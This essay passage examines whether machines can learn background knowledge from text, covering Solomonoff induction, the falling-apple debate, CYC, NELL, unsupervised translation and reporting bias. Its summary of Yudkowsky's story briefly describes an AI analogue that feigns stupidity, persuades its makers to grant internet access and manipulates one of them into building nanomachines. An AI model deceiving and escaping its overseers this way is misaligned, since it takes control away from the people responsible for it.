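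The newest theorem makes very few assumptions about speakers. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, asked how often any system could recover what a speaker meant from the utterance alone. Let $H(M \mid U)$ be the uncertainty about the meaning $M$ that remains after hearing the utterance $U$, measured in bits, and let $|\mathcal{M}|$ be the number of possible meanings. The probability $p$ of getting the meaning right then satisfies

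$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Suppose "It's ready" refers equally often to the tea, the dinner, the bath and the car. Four equally likely meanings leave 2 bits of uncertainty, and the only value of $p$ that satisfies the inequality is 0.25, the same as guessing. No amount of training changes that, because the missing information is about this particular occasion.

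A person shown only those two words would do no better. Cheng and Cotterell count everything except the current utterance as context, including the earlier conversation. A language model would normally also see a previous message such as "I've put the kettle on". If one applies the theorem to the whole conversation instead of its last line, less uncertainty remains and the limit is higher. The theorem is also about what somebody meant, not about general knowledge, and a system could know everything about tea and baths without being able to work out which one is ready.

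Cheng and Cotterell used about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which left out a pronoun that viewers could infer. A simple rule that copied the pronoun when it was present and guessed "I" when it was missing was right 85% of the time. Models with 2 to 14 billion parameters did little better, and all stayed below the calculated limit of about 93%. Models also trained on images had no clear advantage, which is unsurprising because they too were given only the subtitle and not the scene.

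Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, make the broader claim, without a theorem, that text can't fully determine the state of the world behind it, because different states can produce the same description. That is true of a single description, but many descriptions together might still rule out all but one of the states. For their own experiment, they wrote the rules of a game in ordinary language, turned the rules into a simulator, and trained programs in it by reinforcement learning. The programs won about 79% of their games, against 11% for language models working from text. The written rules were enough to build the simulator, so missing information in the text can't be why the language models lost.

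## The objection that a superintelligence would not need the background

A better reasoner might have won those games from the same written rules. The main objection to the ceiling claim makes the same point about everything that text leaves out. Perhaps people need so much background knowledge to follow a book because they are poor at inference. If a far more capable reasoner could work out the missing knowledge from very little data, human readers' need for background would not limit it.

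People often assume, without arguing for it, that a superintelligence would not need the background knowledge. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it would be very hard to give a machine human ethics. Reviewing the book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) suggested a simple method: pick some admirable people who are now dead, and tell the system to do nothing that they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. The system would know all about them, Davis wrote, "because it has read all their biographies on the web".

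But biographies leave out most of what the system would need. One catastrophe Bostrom describes is a machine that turns the whole galaxy into paperclips. No biographer of Florence Nightingale would mention that she would have objected to this, so the system would have to infer it from what it knew about her and about people in general. Davis admitted that his plan is "completely impossible until we have an AI with a very powerful understanding", and said the same of Bostrom's proposals. He assumed that a superintelligence would already have the background, which doesn't explain how it could get it.

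Davis also accused Bostrom of treating great intelligence as virtual omnipotence. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom claims nothing so strong. The objection assumes only that a better reasoner could learn vastly more from the same evidence, not that it would be omnipotent. The best-known argument for this assumption is made in a short story.

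### The story of the flickering stars

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day, stars across the sky begin to become exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, one star each second, and people record the changes as a string of bits.

They soon notice that each group of 32 bits closely resembles the one before it. After about five hours, the string begins to roughly repeat itself at bit 16,385, the start of the 513th group. The data therefore look like a grid 512 cells wide in which neighbouring cells are similar, as in a picture. The stars stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks, which makes a single grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits each.

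Two theories remain after years of analysis. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step under a simple rule. Because a theory might fit only the data it was built on, scientists show bright students just the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

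Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. After another ten years, a third grid shows how the movements change over time, and physicists have to revise their laws substantially. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens who send the grids stand for its makers. Millennia later, the grids show creatures signing with their tentacles, trying to teach the humans the word for "rock". The humans infer how such creatures might have evolved and how they think. They pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, read the aliens' physics papers and get a gullible alien to mix chemicals that build nanomachines. For the aliens, all this takes three days from the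 start of the conversation.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though it might still favor Newton's theory. He added that it might guess General Relativity from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

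One reader objected that the people in the story grew up in a rich world and learned to think there. They bring cryptography, physics and evolutionary theory to the message, so they do not lack background knowledge. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in his essay, arguing that mathematicians who had never seen a three-dimensional space projected onto a flat surface would still think of the idea, just as Riemann developed his geometry before Einstein had a use for it. That is plausible for geometry, but the humans learn how the aliens think and how their technology works from much more evidence, including conversations with the aliens and the aliens' own writing.

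### The ideal reasoner behind the story

Yudkowsky compared his scientists with *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats the data as a string of bits, and every computer program that could print such a string as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. When a new bit of data arrives, the method discards every program that predicted it wrongly. The probability it gives to a 1 coming next is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs predicting a 1. (The full theory also covers data with random elements.)

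The method comes with a guarantee. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the real data. That program never makes a mistake, so the method never discards it, and the probability it gives to the whole string is always at least $2^{-K}$. Write $M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability it gives to the real bit at position $t$ after seeing all the earlier ones. The total penalty, which is the same quantity that language models minimise in training, then has a limit:

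$$-\sum_t \log_2 M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \le K$$

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a closely related upper bound of $K \ln 2$ on the sum of the amounts by which these probabilities fall short of 1.

Suppose $K$ is 500. Each time the method gives the real next bit a probability of one half or less, its total loss grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 500 times, even if the data go on forever. This is a strong guarantee because it holds for any string that a program can print.

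But the promise is about predictions, and a method can predict well without finding the true laws. Suppose that describing a video of an apple takes 400 more bits with general relativity than with the rule that things speed up downwards at a constant rate. The simpler rule starts with odds of $2^{400}$ to 1 in its favour, or about $10^{120}$ to 1. Every frame that both theories predict equally well leaves those odds unchanged, so the method could predict falling apples perfectly for a thousand years and still give general relativity almost no weight. But 400 bits of evidence for general relativity, the size of a 50-letter text file, would make the odds even. The outcome therefore depends on whether the video contains such evidence.

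The bound also doesn't determine how soon the errors will stop. $K$ has to cover everything in the data, including the camera's position and the apple's shape as well as the laws of physics. An uncompressed 640 by 480 webcam image at 24 bits per pixel has about 7.4 million bits. If the shortest program for the video is 10 million bits long, the method could do no better than random guessing for the entire first frame and still satisfy the bound.

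In one sense, Yudkowsky's claim is also trivially true of Solomonoff induction, because its hypotheses include every theory that a program can express, including general relativity, before it receives any data. The claim is interesting only if a few frames of video would give general relativity enough weight to matter.

Nobody can build such a reasoner. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof. If a predictor that runs on a computer could eventually learn every string that a program can print, then another program could run that predictor at each step and print a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor would never learn the resulting string, so no such predictor can exist. Computers can approximate Solomonoff induction, and with unlimited time the approximation reaches the right answer. But it isn't guaranteed to get closer at each step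 (*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, 2022), so an approximation stopped early may be far off.

Sterkenburg also points out that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that changing the language can change the probability of any particular string by any factor. So the mathematics alone doesn't establish that general relativity is simple enough to be an early guess.

### What a falling apple reveals

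In a 2023 reply to the webcam claim, a computational physicist who writes as titotal accepted that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from its first few images. If an apple turned slightly between two frames, the shift in its markings could reveal that it was a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could suggest that things accelerate.

Three frames would not show that the acceleration was constant, though, because some constant acceleration exactly fits any three heights at three different times. The fourth frame is the first that can test whether the acceleration is constant. After that, the benefit of each new frame shrinks quickly, and frame 21 adds little information about the fall to the first 20.

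Even a perfect record of the fall wouldn't be enough to explain it. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with the same force. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an unseen object some $10^{25}$ times as massive as anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side even seem to count against it, since they don't visibly move towards each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, but this doesn't undermine the argument.) A gentle breeze would push the apples billions of times harder than they pull on each other. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a housing to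 keep out the wind.

Evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even harder to find. The classic evidence was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the bending of starlight near the sun by about 0.0005 degrees. titotal also showed readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, then revealed that both came from animation software that contained neither theory of gravity.

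Commenters debated this at length on the forum version of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* One pointed out that general relativity and Newton's law make the same predictions about apples, to within any precision a webcam could measure. Newton's theory is therefore preferable only if it is simpler, and it might not be simpler to a mind fluent in curved geometry. titotal replied that for an apple in a room, a constant downward force is simpler than either theory. The commenter answered that a theory can be simple to state even if it is hard to compute with, but declined to defend the claim about three frames.

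Others thought the light in the image would reveal more than the apple's fall. The colours of glowing objects, for instance, helped lead physicists to quantum theory. But a webcam records only three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, which is too few to reconstruct a spectrum. The commenter who had suggested using the apple's spectrum agreed that this made the problem substantially harder. Another commenter argued that apples couldn't exist in a purely Newtonian world, because chemistry depends on deeper laws, so seeing an apple would be evidence for those laws. titotal's animated apple is a good answer to this, although some readers replied that whoever made the animation must also live in a world with laws of some kind.

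titotal's argument is stronger on the specific claim. A few frames fit many theories, and nothing in them singles out general relativity. Yudkowsky's broader point, that images contain far more than most people notice, is well supported. expertium's *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* describes how Trevor Rainbolt, who is known for working out where photographs were taken, correctly identified Indonesia from a picture of nothing but blue sky. But Rainbolt could do this only because he already knew a lot about what different countries look like. His success shows the value of background knowledge and gives no reason to think that a superintelligence could do without it.

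### Limits of data and limits of reasoning

A reasoner can fail to infer a fact for two reasons. One is a *limit of data*, where the evidence would have been the same even if the fact had been different. The other is a *limit of reasoning*, where the evidence settles the matter but the reasoner can't work out the answer with the time and computing power it has. More intelligence can help with a limit of reasoning, but it can't remove a limit of data. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that a bit of data conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He complained that people assume the limit of data must be close to what humans can already do.

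In 2022 a member of the same forum tested how far limited minds could get. Participants in *Contest: An Alien Message* received a file with no explanation and had two weeks to find the process that generated it. They needed only two days, and the winning solution reproduced the file exactly. The file contained 2,095 numbers from a short program that repeatedly took two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and added $xy+1$, $x-y$ and $y-x$ to the end of the list, halving any number that grew too large.

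The organiser conceded in *Alien Message Contest Solution* that the puzzle had been too easy. A participant recognised the numbers' standard computer format, and the file recorded the entire process, whereas scientists usually see only part of what they study. A harder sequel, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, used a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author expected that nobody would solve it. If that was right, the difficulty would be mostly in the reasoning, because the file again contained the program's complete output.

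A superintelligence would do better at such puzzles, but it couldn't try every possible program. There are about $3 \times 10^{150}$ programs of 500 bits. If each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe tested a billion programs a second for 100 billion years, they would test only about $3 \times 10^{107}$. Any real system therefore has to make good guesses about what to try first. Those guesses rely on something it has learned or something its designers built in, and both are a kind of background knowledge.

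*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves a related result about learners that come close to the ideal. If a learner's average total penalty is $\eta$ bits higher than the ideal predictor's, its extra prediction error is at most of order $\eta$ when averaged over all possible worlds, with simple worlds counting for more. But in a single world of complexity $K$, the extra error can be of order $\eta \cdot 2^K$. So a learner that is close to ideal on average can still predict very badly in a complex world.

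Messages are easier to interpret when the sender wants people to understand them. In *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017), the astronomer René Heller reported posting a pretend alien message of 1,902,341 bits online. Its seven pages included a list of prime numbers and four pictures. Within about five weeks he received 66 correct solutions, roughly half of them worked out without help from public discussions. To find that the aliens were 2.45 metres tall, solvers had to recognise a unit of length based on constants of nature. Heller noted that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, because the receivers will have learned the same science as the sender.

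### From physics to human affairs

The objection is strongest for the laws of physics, because they hold everywhere and may be short. But customs vary from place to place, so someone who knew every law of physics would still have to find out which side of the road people drive on in Japan, or whether a polite guest there refuses the first offer of tea.

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) discusses an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark that helps explain the difference. A very short program can list all the whole numbers, but picking out one particular number $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. Similarly, a few simple laws might allow every possible history, but specifying which one happened would take far more information. Suppose a society has 20 customs, each of which could equally well have gone one of two ways, independently of the others. There are then about a million possible societies,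 and no reasoner can reliably identify the real one with fewer than 20 bits of evidence. Real customs are connected, and some are more likely than others, so fewer bits might do, but the reasoner would still need some.

A superintelligence also couldn't calculate how history went. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain that small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Beyond about ten days, for example, detailed weather forecasts are worse than guesses based on past weather at the same place. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for the same reason. A commenter on Yudkowsky's story similarly argued that a video of a falling rock can't reveal how its makers think, because any number of alien species could have made it. Another replied that the laws of physics must constrain minds to some extent,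 but agreed that one would have to ask the aliens questions.

But a library contains far more evidence about people than a webcam pointed at an apple. If guests in novels keep refusing tea and then accepting it when the host asks again, a good reasoner could learn the custom even if no one states it. So the objection applies to human affairs if it is changed to say that a superintelligence could learn much more than people do from the enormous amount of data that exists, rather than that it could manage with very little. (AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go without studying human games, could generate all the data it needed from the rules, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for human life.) A system would also have to learn to read before it could use the library in this way.

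## The bootstrapping problem and early attempts to solve it

Even a superintelligence that could infer everything writers leave unsaid would face the bootstrapping problem if it became that capable by reading. At the start of its training, it would lack both the background knowledge that writers assume and the ability to infer it.

This reply doesn't rule out a solution. A system might get its first knowledge from cameras or from people who type it in. It might also learn something from text before understanding any of it. For decades, researchers mostly tried typing the knowledge in. Language models instead start with text they don't understand.

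### An argument about teaching a machine to read

*A Simple Solution to the FAI Problem*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the only way to get friendly AI (FAI), meaning AI that is good for humanity, is to raise a machine as we raise children. According to the post, understanding a statement requires knowing what would make it true. For example, nobody could explain what the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" means without saying that it is true if snow is white. Speaker and listener must therefore be familiar with a shared world, and nobody can program that familiarity into a machine because it comes only from experience.

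One commenter complained that the claims become more extravagant as the post goes on. The argument has a gap in the middle, where it moves from premises about what people need to recognise a machine as a thinker to a conclusion about what the machine needs to think.

Another commenter asked how the author could know that a program given "a million books and a million hours of home videos" would not become familiar with the world. The author accepted that this would count as familiarity, but said the trouble would be "teaching it to read", because the AI could understand the books only if it already shared a world with the people who wrote them.

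The commenter thought that would be easy. An AI given a large body of text would look for patterns and soon figure out the meaning, like the people decoding the flickering stars in Yudkowsky's story. The author replied that those people already had a language and were translating, which is a very different problem from learning a first language.

That is a good objection to using the story as evidence, but it doesn't show that patterns can't teach a first language. When someone asked how children learn one, the author admitted that we have no good idea. A baby who says "mama" probably doesn't mean anything by it yet, and there is probably "no hard black line" after which the baby does. The author allowed that recognising patterns and meanings might be a fair description of how children learn, but insisted that nobody could program it. This concession weakens the argument more than the author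 seems to have noticed, because if understanding comes by degrees, a learner with a little of it may be able to use it to gain more.

A commenter also offered SHRDLU as a counterexample. This program, from around 1970, could follow English instructions such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world. The author correctly answered that SHRDLU did not learn its language and that its conversations were about a world it shared with the user. SHRDLU's programmer had supplied the grammar and the blocks, so the program did not have to learn to read and the bootstrapping problem did not arise.

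The best argument against the post was that if an AI learned about the world from long experience and someone made seven thousand copies of it, each copy would know what the original knew without having experienced anything. The author replied that our only strong evidence of the copies' intelligence would be their resemblance to the original, but this is again a point about how we recognize intelligence. If the copies do know things, then experience matters only because of what it leaves in the machine, and another process that left the same thing would work just as well. Experiments can then test whether learning from text can be such a process.

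### A million axioms to prime the pump

Lenat had encountered the bootstrapping problem in engineering work in the early 1980s. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. A program that knows something about police and demonstrators can easily tell which is meant, but a program that can't yet work out such sentences will struggle to learn about police and demonstrators by reading. In a 1995 article, Lenat called this a chicken-and-egg relationship and thought it applied to all machine learning, because "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows".

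Lenat's doctoral project also gave him a reason to want a large amount of starting knowledge. The project, a program called AM, began with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other concepts, and then stopped finding worthwhile ones.

His plan for CYC was therefore to write about a million axioms by hand, enough to "prime the pump". From the mid-1990s, the system would use them to learn more through reading and machine learning. The axioms were things that almost nobody would put in a book, even one for children. For example, people don't eat in their sleep, nobody remembers the future, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table.

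Bar-Hillel had objected that people know infinitely many facts. CYC's builders partly answered this with general rules. CYC covered about a thousand occupations, and one rule stated that people in one occupation are rarely in another unless one is a kind of the other. This replaced about a million separate rules, such as that surgeons are rarely masons. Exceptions were a harder problem. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can't see either. To handle exceptions, the builders treated each assertion as true by default and attached it to one or more contexts, such as a wedding, a camping trip or a supermarket.

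By 1995 the CYC project had taken about a hundred person-years. Lenat wrote that CYC was moving towards the point where it could support reading and learning, and that hopes for the next ten years were very high.

Nine years later the system had more than 2.2 million facts and rules, and people were still adding them. Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues wrote in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, a report from Lenat's company, Cycorp, that comprehensive common sense would take substantially more. The knowledge already in CYC did speed things up. One tool searched web pages about cafés and listed nouns that might name things cafés sell. It relied on CYC's English dictionary and its existing knowledge of which kinds of things are for sale. People could review 609 such suggestions an hour, and they accepted 414 of them as true. CYC could also reject some absurd entries by itself. It would have rejected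 the claim that Michael Witbrock was a piece of lawn furniture, because it had a rule that no animal is a manufactured product.

General rules were harder to get. A learning program produced about 300 of them from the facts in CYC, and a reviewer could check about 20 an hour. Only 7.5% were correct as they stood, and another 35% needed minor editing. A reviewer therefore got 1.5 correct rules and seven repairable ones an hour, while experts writing rules from scratch produced about three. So the program's suggestions probably saved time, but a person had to judge every one. Checking suggested facts automatically against text was "still a very open research problem".

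CYC did find commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, which again involved adding new information to the knowledge base. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the system grew to about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million, or roughly $7 an assertion. Liu concluded that the project had failed, since the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Chaudhri, Baru, Witbrock and colleagues write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource for AI persists.

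CYC's history is strong evidence that a few million hand-written axioms, in the form CYC used, were not enough for a machine to start reading by itself, but much weaker evidence that a machine needs hand-written knowledge before it can read. Lenat saw no alternative in 1984, but language models later learned to resolve pronouns like the one in the police example without hand-written axioms.

### Programs that learned by reading

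In the 2000s other groups tried to get machines to read by starting with less initial knowledge or using easier texts. They were motivated partly by the expense of encoding knowledge by hand. In Project Halo, funded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, three teams manually translated about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into logic so that their programs could answer exam questions. Friedland and colleagues (2004) put the cost at around $10,000 a page in *Project Halo*.

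Barker and colleagues (2007), in *Learning by Reading*, connected existing language software to existing reasoning software and gave the combined system about 80 texts on the human heart. The language software turned each sentence into a simple logical form, and the reasoning software tried to fit the result into a library of general concepts. Barker and colleagues thought the results good enough to justify building more such systems. But the texts were short and covered one narrow subject, and people had built the concept library in advance.

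A system called Learning Reader came closest to Lenat's original plan. Forbus and colleagues (2007) gave it a large amount of knowledge from CYC and had it read stories about the Middle East in simplified English. Between stories, it generated questions about what it had read and tried to answer them, a step called rumination. It could answer about a tenth of the test questions before reading, more than a third afterwards, and about half with rumination. A system that starts with background knowledge can therefore learn by reading, at least if people simplify the text first.

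*Open Information Extraction from the Web* (Banko et al., 2007) describes TextRunner, a system that extracted statements of relationships from ordinary web pages. TextRunner first ran a grammar program over a small sample of sentences and used simple rules to decide which groups of words looked like reliable statements, such as "Edison – invented – the phonograph". These examples trained a much faster program, which then went through nine million web pages. Researchers call this *self-supervised* learning because the system labels its own training examples. TextRunner produced about 7.8 million well-formed statements, of which roughly 80% were correct. People had still written the rules and annotated the sentences used to train the grammar program.

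The most ambitious of these systems was NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which began running at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010. Its makers gave it 123 categories, such as cities and companies, and 55 relationships between them, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL searched 500 million web pages for phrases that tended to surround these examples. If "mayor of" often came before the cities on its list, NELL used that phrase to find more cities, then used the new cities to find more phrases. It cross-checked the results of several learning methods and applied constraints, such as that nothing is both a city and a person.

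After 67 days NELL had added about 242,000 beliefs. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson et al., 2010) estimated that 74% were correct. But accuracy fell from about 90% in the first third of the run to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. *The New York Times* reported one reason in 2010. NELL had correctly learned that cookies are baked goods, but then it added internet cookies to the category. Because people write about deleting internet cookies the same way they write about deleting files, NELL concluded that computer files were baked goods too. Its makers began to correct such errors by hand.

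NELL shows that a learner can start with a little knowledge and use text to get much more, but also that its errors can lead to more errors. It provides little evidence about learning background knowledge, because both NELL and TextRunner mainly collected what web pages state. Many pages come close to stating that cookies are baked goods, but far fewer state that the water in a boiled kettle is hot.

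### How rough guesses can improve each other

This circularity prevents learning only if a learner has to understand a sentence before it can learn anything from it. Bar-Hillel's pen example is a convenient test. To tell which kind of pen a sentence is about, a reader needs to know what goes with each kind, but to learn that from text, the reader must already know which kind each sentence is about.

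Suppose a program has neither piece of knowledge. It assumes only that "pen" has two equally common meanings, A and B, and it reads 100 invented sentences about pens. Each one mentions either ink or a toddler, and either a leak or a gate:

| | Leak | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 40 | 10 |
| Toddler | 10 | 40 |

The program begins with a random guess that 60% of sentences about A mention ink and 40% of sentences about B do. For leaks, it starts at 50% for both. It then makes repeated passes through the sentences. In each pass, it uses its current percentages to calculate how likely each sentence is to be about A, then recalculates the percentages, counting a sentence that is 60% likely to be about A as 0.6 of a sentence about A.

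On the first pass, each ink sentence has a 0.6 probability of being about A, and each toddler sentence has a 0.4 probability. The leak sentences therefore contribute 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 to A's total of 50, or 56%. The program has used a guess about ink to learn something about leaks. On the next pass, it can use leaks as a clue to the meaning of "pen", which improves its percentage for ink.

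| Passes completed | Sentences about A that mention ink | Sentences about A that mention a leak | Probability that a sentence with ink and a leak is about A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 60% | 56% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 63% | 62% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 77% | 76% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 89% | 89% | 0.98 |

Now the program reads ten more sentences in which a box is in a pen. Nine mention a gate and one mentions a leak. Using what it has learned so far, it attributes about 8.1 of the ten to B, the playpen. If it then reads "The box was in the pen" with no other clue, it gives odds of about four to one for B. Nobody has given it the size of any object or labelled which pen any sentence was about.

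This is a small case of a standard statistical method called *expectation–maximisation*. The method needs a correlation in the data, so the passes would change nothing if ink and leaks were unrelated, with 25 sentences in each cell of the first table. It also needs a small random imbalance at the start, because nothing would change if the program started with exactly 50% everywhere. With the opposite imbalance, A would have become the playpen.

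The method can also settle on a bad answer, since each pass builds on the mistakes of the previous one. Keeping guesses uncertain helps because later evidence can still overturn them. NELL was more vulnerable to this because it promoted its best guesses to beliefs and then learned from them.

The program has learned an association between words, not why a box goes with a playpen. It would probably fail on a sentence about a tiny box inside a hollow writing pen. To do better it would need to track size, which would take many more kinds of sentence and a model that can represent more than two meanings.

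During pretraining, a language model gets better at handling words and facts together, because the same parameters serve for both. It has no list of meanings and no separate steps for learning each. It starts learning well before it can do anything like reading. Chang and Bergen's *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022) found that models first learn roughly how common each word is, then which words tend to follow which, and only later make predictions that depend on more of the context. Each of these steps lowers the penalty for wrong predictions, and the first requires no understanding.

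So Lenat may have been right that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows, but a learner can start out knowing almost nothing. Engineers still have to provide the network and the rule for adjusting it, but not any facts about pens. This explains only how a learner can get started, not how much it will learn.

### Translation without a dictionary

The LessWrong author's distinction between translating and learning a first language has since become easier to test. Computer scientists have built programs that start out knowing neither of two languages and learn to translate between them without a dictionary or any translated text.

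Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, gave a program separate collections of English and French sentences. An earlier method supplied the first rough list of word translations. It represents each word as a point in space, with words used in similar ways close together, and rotates the French points until their overall shape matches that of the English points. If "tea", "coffee" and "cup" form a cluster in English, "thé", "café" and "tasse" should form a similar cluster in French.

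The program used the list to turn French sentences into bad English, word by word, and then trained itself to recover the original French from the bad English. It did the same in the other direction. As its translations improved, so did the examples it was learning from, much as in the pen example. In the end it translated about as well as a conventional system trained on 100,000 sentences paired with their translations.

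This works only if the two shapes are similar enough. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that matching words this way did much worse when the languages had very different grammar or the texts covered different subjects. Between English and Finnish it got almost nothing right. But the results became far more reliable when the program started from words spelled the same in both languages, which suggests that a very small amount of prior knowledge can be enough where the patterns alone are too weak.

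In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2023) studied a harder case, whether anyone could translate the calls of sperm whales. These whales don't live as we do, and as far as we know, their communication isn't structured like our languages. The researchers propose considering many possible translators and keeping the one whose output makes the most sense. In one of their simplified models, some texts are nonsense, and a wrong translator will eventually produce one.

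A rough calculation shows why this could work. Suppose there are a million wrong translators, and each has an independent 10% chance of turning each message into nonsense. The chance that one of them produces no nonsense in 100 messages is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.000027, so about 27 would remain. After 200 messages, the expected number remaining is 0.0007. The number of messages needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A richer language can make the task easier because it gives a wrong translator more ways to produce nonsense. But if a wrong translator always produces sensible text, more messages will never eliminate it.

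The method also needs a good estimate of how plausible each English text is as a translation. Goldwasser and colleagues assume this is available and could come from a language model. The translator therefore already has a language and a good deal of knowledge about the world, as in the situation the LessWrong author described. An estimate based only on human life might also lead the method to reject a correct translation of something whales often say.

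Whether patterns are enough thus depends on how many ways of matching them fit equally well. Suppose two languages each have words for left and right, and all the texts describe seating plans, with sentences such as "Ann is to the left of Bob, so Bob is to the right of Ann." Swapping the two words gives equally sensible seating plans, so no number of them will show which word means left. Sentences about handwriting could settle it, because in both languages one of the two words will describe the writing hand far more often than the other. This works only if most people who use each language are right-handed.

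Matching words to things is a similar problem, with images in place of the second language. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus and colleagues (2025) compared the pattern of similarities among words in a language model with the pattern among pictures in a vision model. For small sets of categories, they could match words to pictures better than chance without any labelled examples. If this works on a larger scale, a learner would not need to see a kettle while learning to read, and someone could connect the word to the object afterwards.

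## Counting what text leaves unsaid and testing whether models know it

Matching words to pictures by their patterns works only if the way people use words resembles the world. Writers systematically distort this resemblance by reporting the unusual and skipping the obvious. Researchers have measured this reporting bias by counting words, then tested whether language models inherit it.

### Murder, breathing and plane crashes

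The best-known counts come from *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013), which used Google's word counts for about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" to "breathed" brings the total to only about 1.9 million. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time", and "won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although nearly every race has at least as many losers as winners.

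The ratios depend on the counting method. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "A person may breathe". It produced 41,215 claims about breathing and 16,890 about murder, partly because it discards any claim about murder that doesn't include a victim. But neither method's ratio is close to the real one, since people take more than 20,000 breaths a day.

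Crashes allow a better comparison, because the US government publishes the real numbers:

| | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column divides web mentions from any year or country by one country's crashes in one year, so its values are useful only for comparing rows. A plane crash gets about 2,700 times as many mentions as a motorcycle crash.

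Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. People leave out what their listeners already know, as Grice pointed out, and they write about what interests them. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed, even if the number is unsurprising, but not the number of chipmunks killed. People also leave out unusual things that don't matter, like a scratch on someone's left arm. A learner therefore can't correct the bias by assuming that whatever writers rarely mention is common, because they rarely mention either gallbladders, which nearly everyone has, or scratched arms, which are unusual.

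Entering knowledge by hand doesn't avoid the problem. According to Lenat, CYC once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that time in its knowledge base were famous.

Some sentences imply facts that writers leave unstated. "Both my legs hurt" suggests that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses usually break, and "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep every day. Like the proofs that treat omission as evidence, these examples suggest that a learner could use writers' habits to recover what they leave out. Gordon and Van Durme were unsure how much a learner could recover this way. At worst, they wrote, reporting bias might set "an upper bound" on how much human knowledge a system can learn from text. That bound would be lower than the one in the ceiling claim. Word counts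 can't show whether the lower bound exists, because a learner can use much more than word frequency.

### What early models made of it

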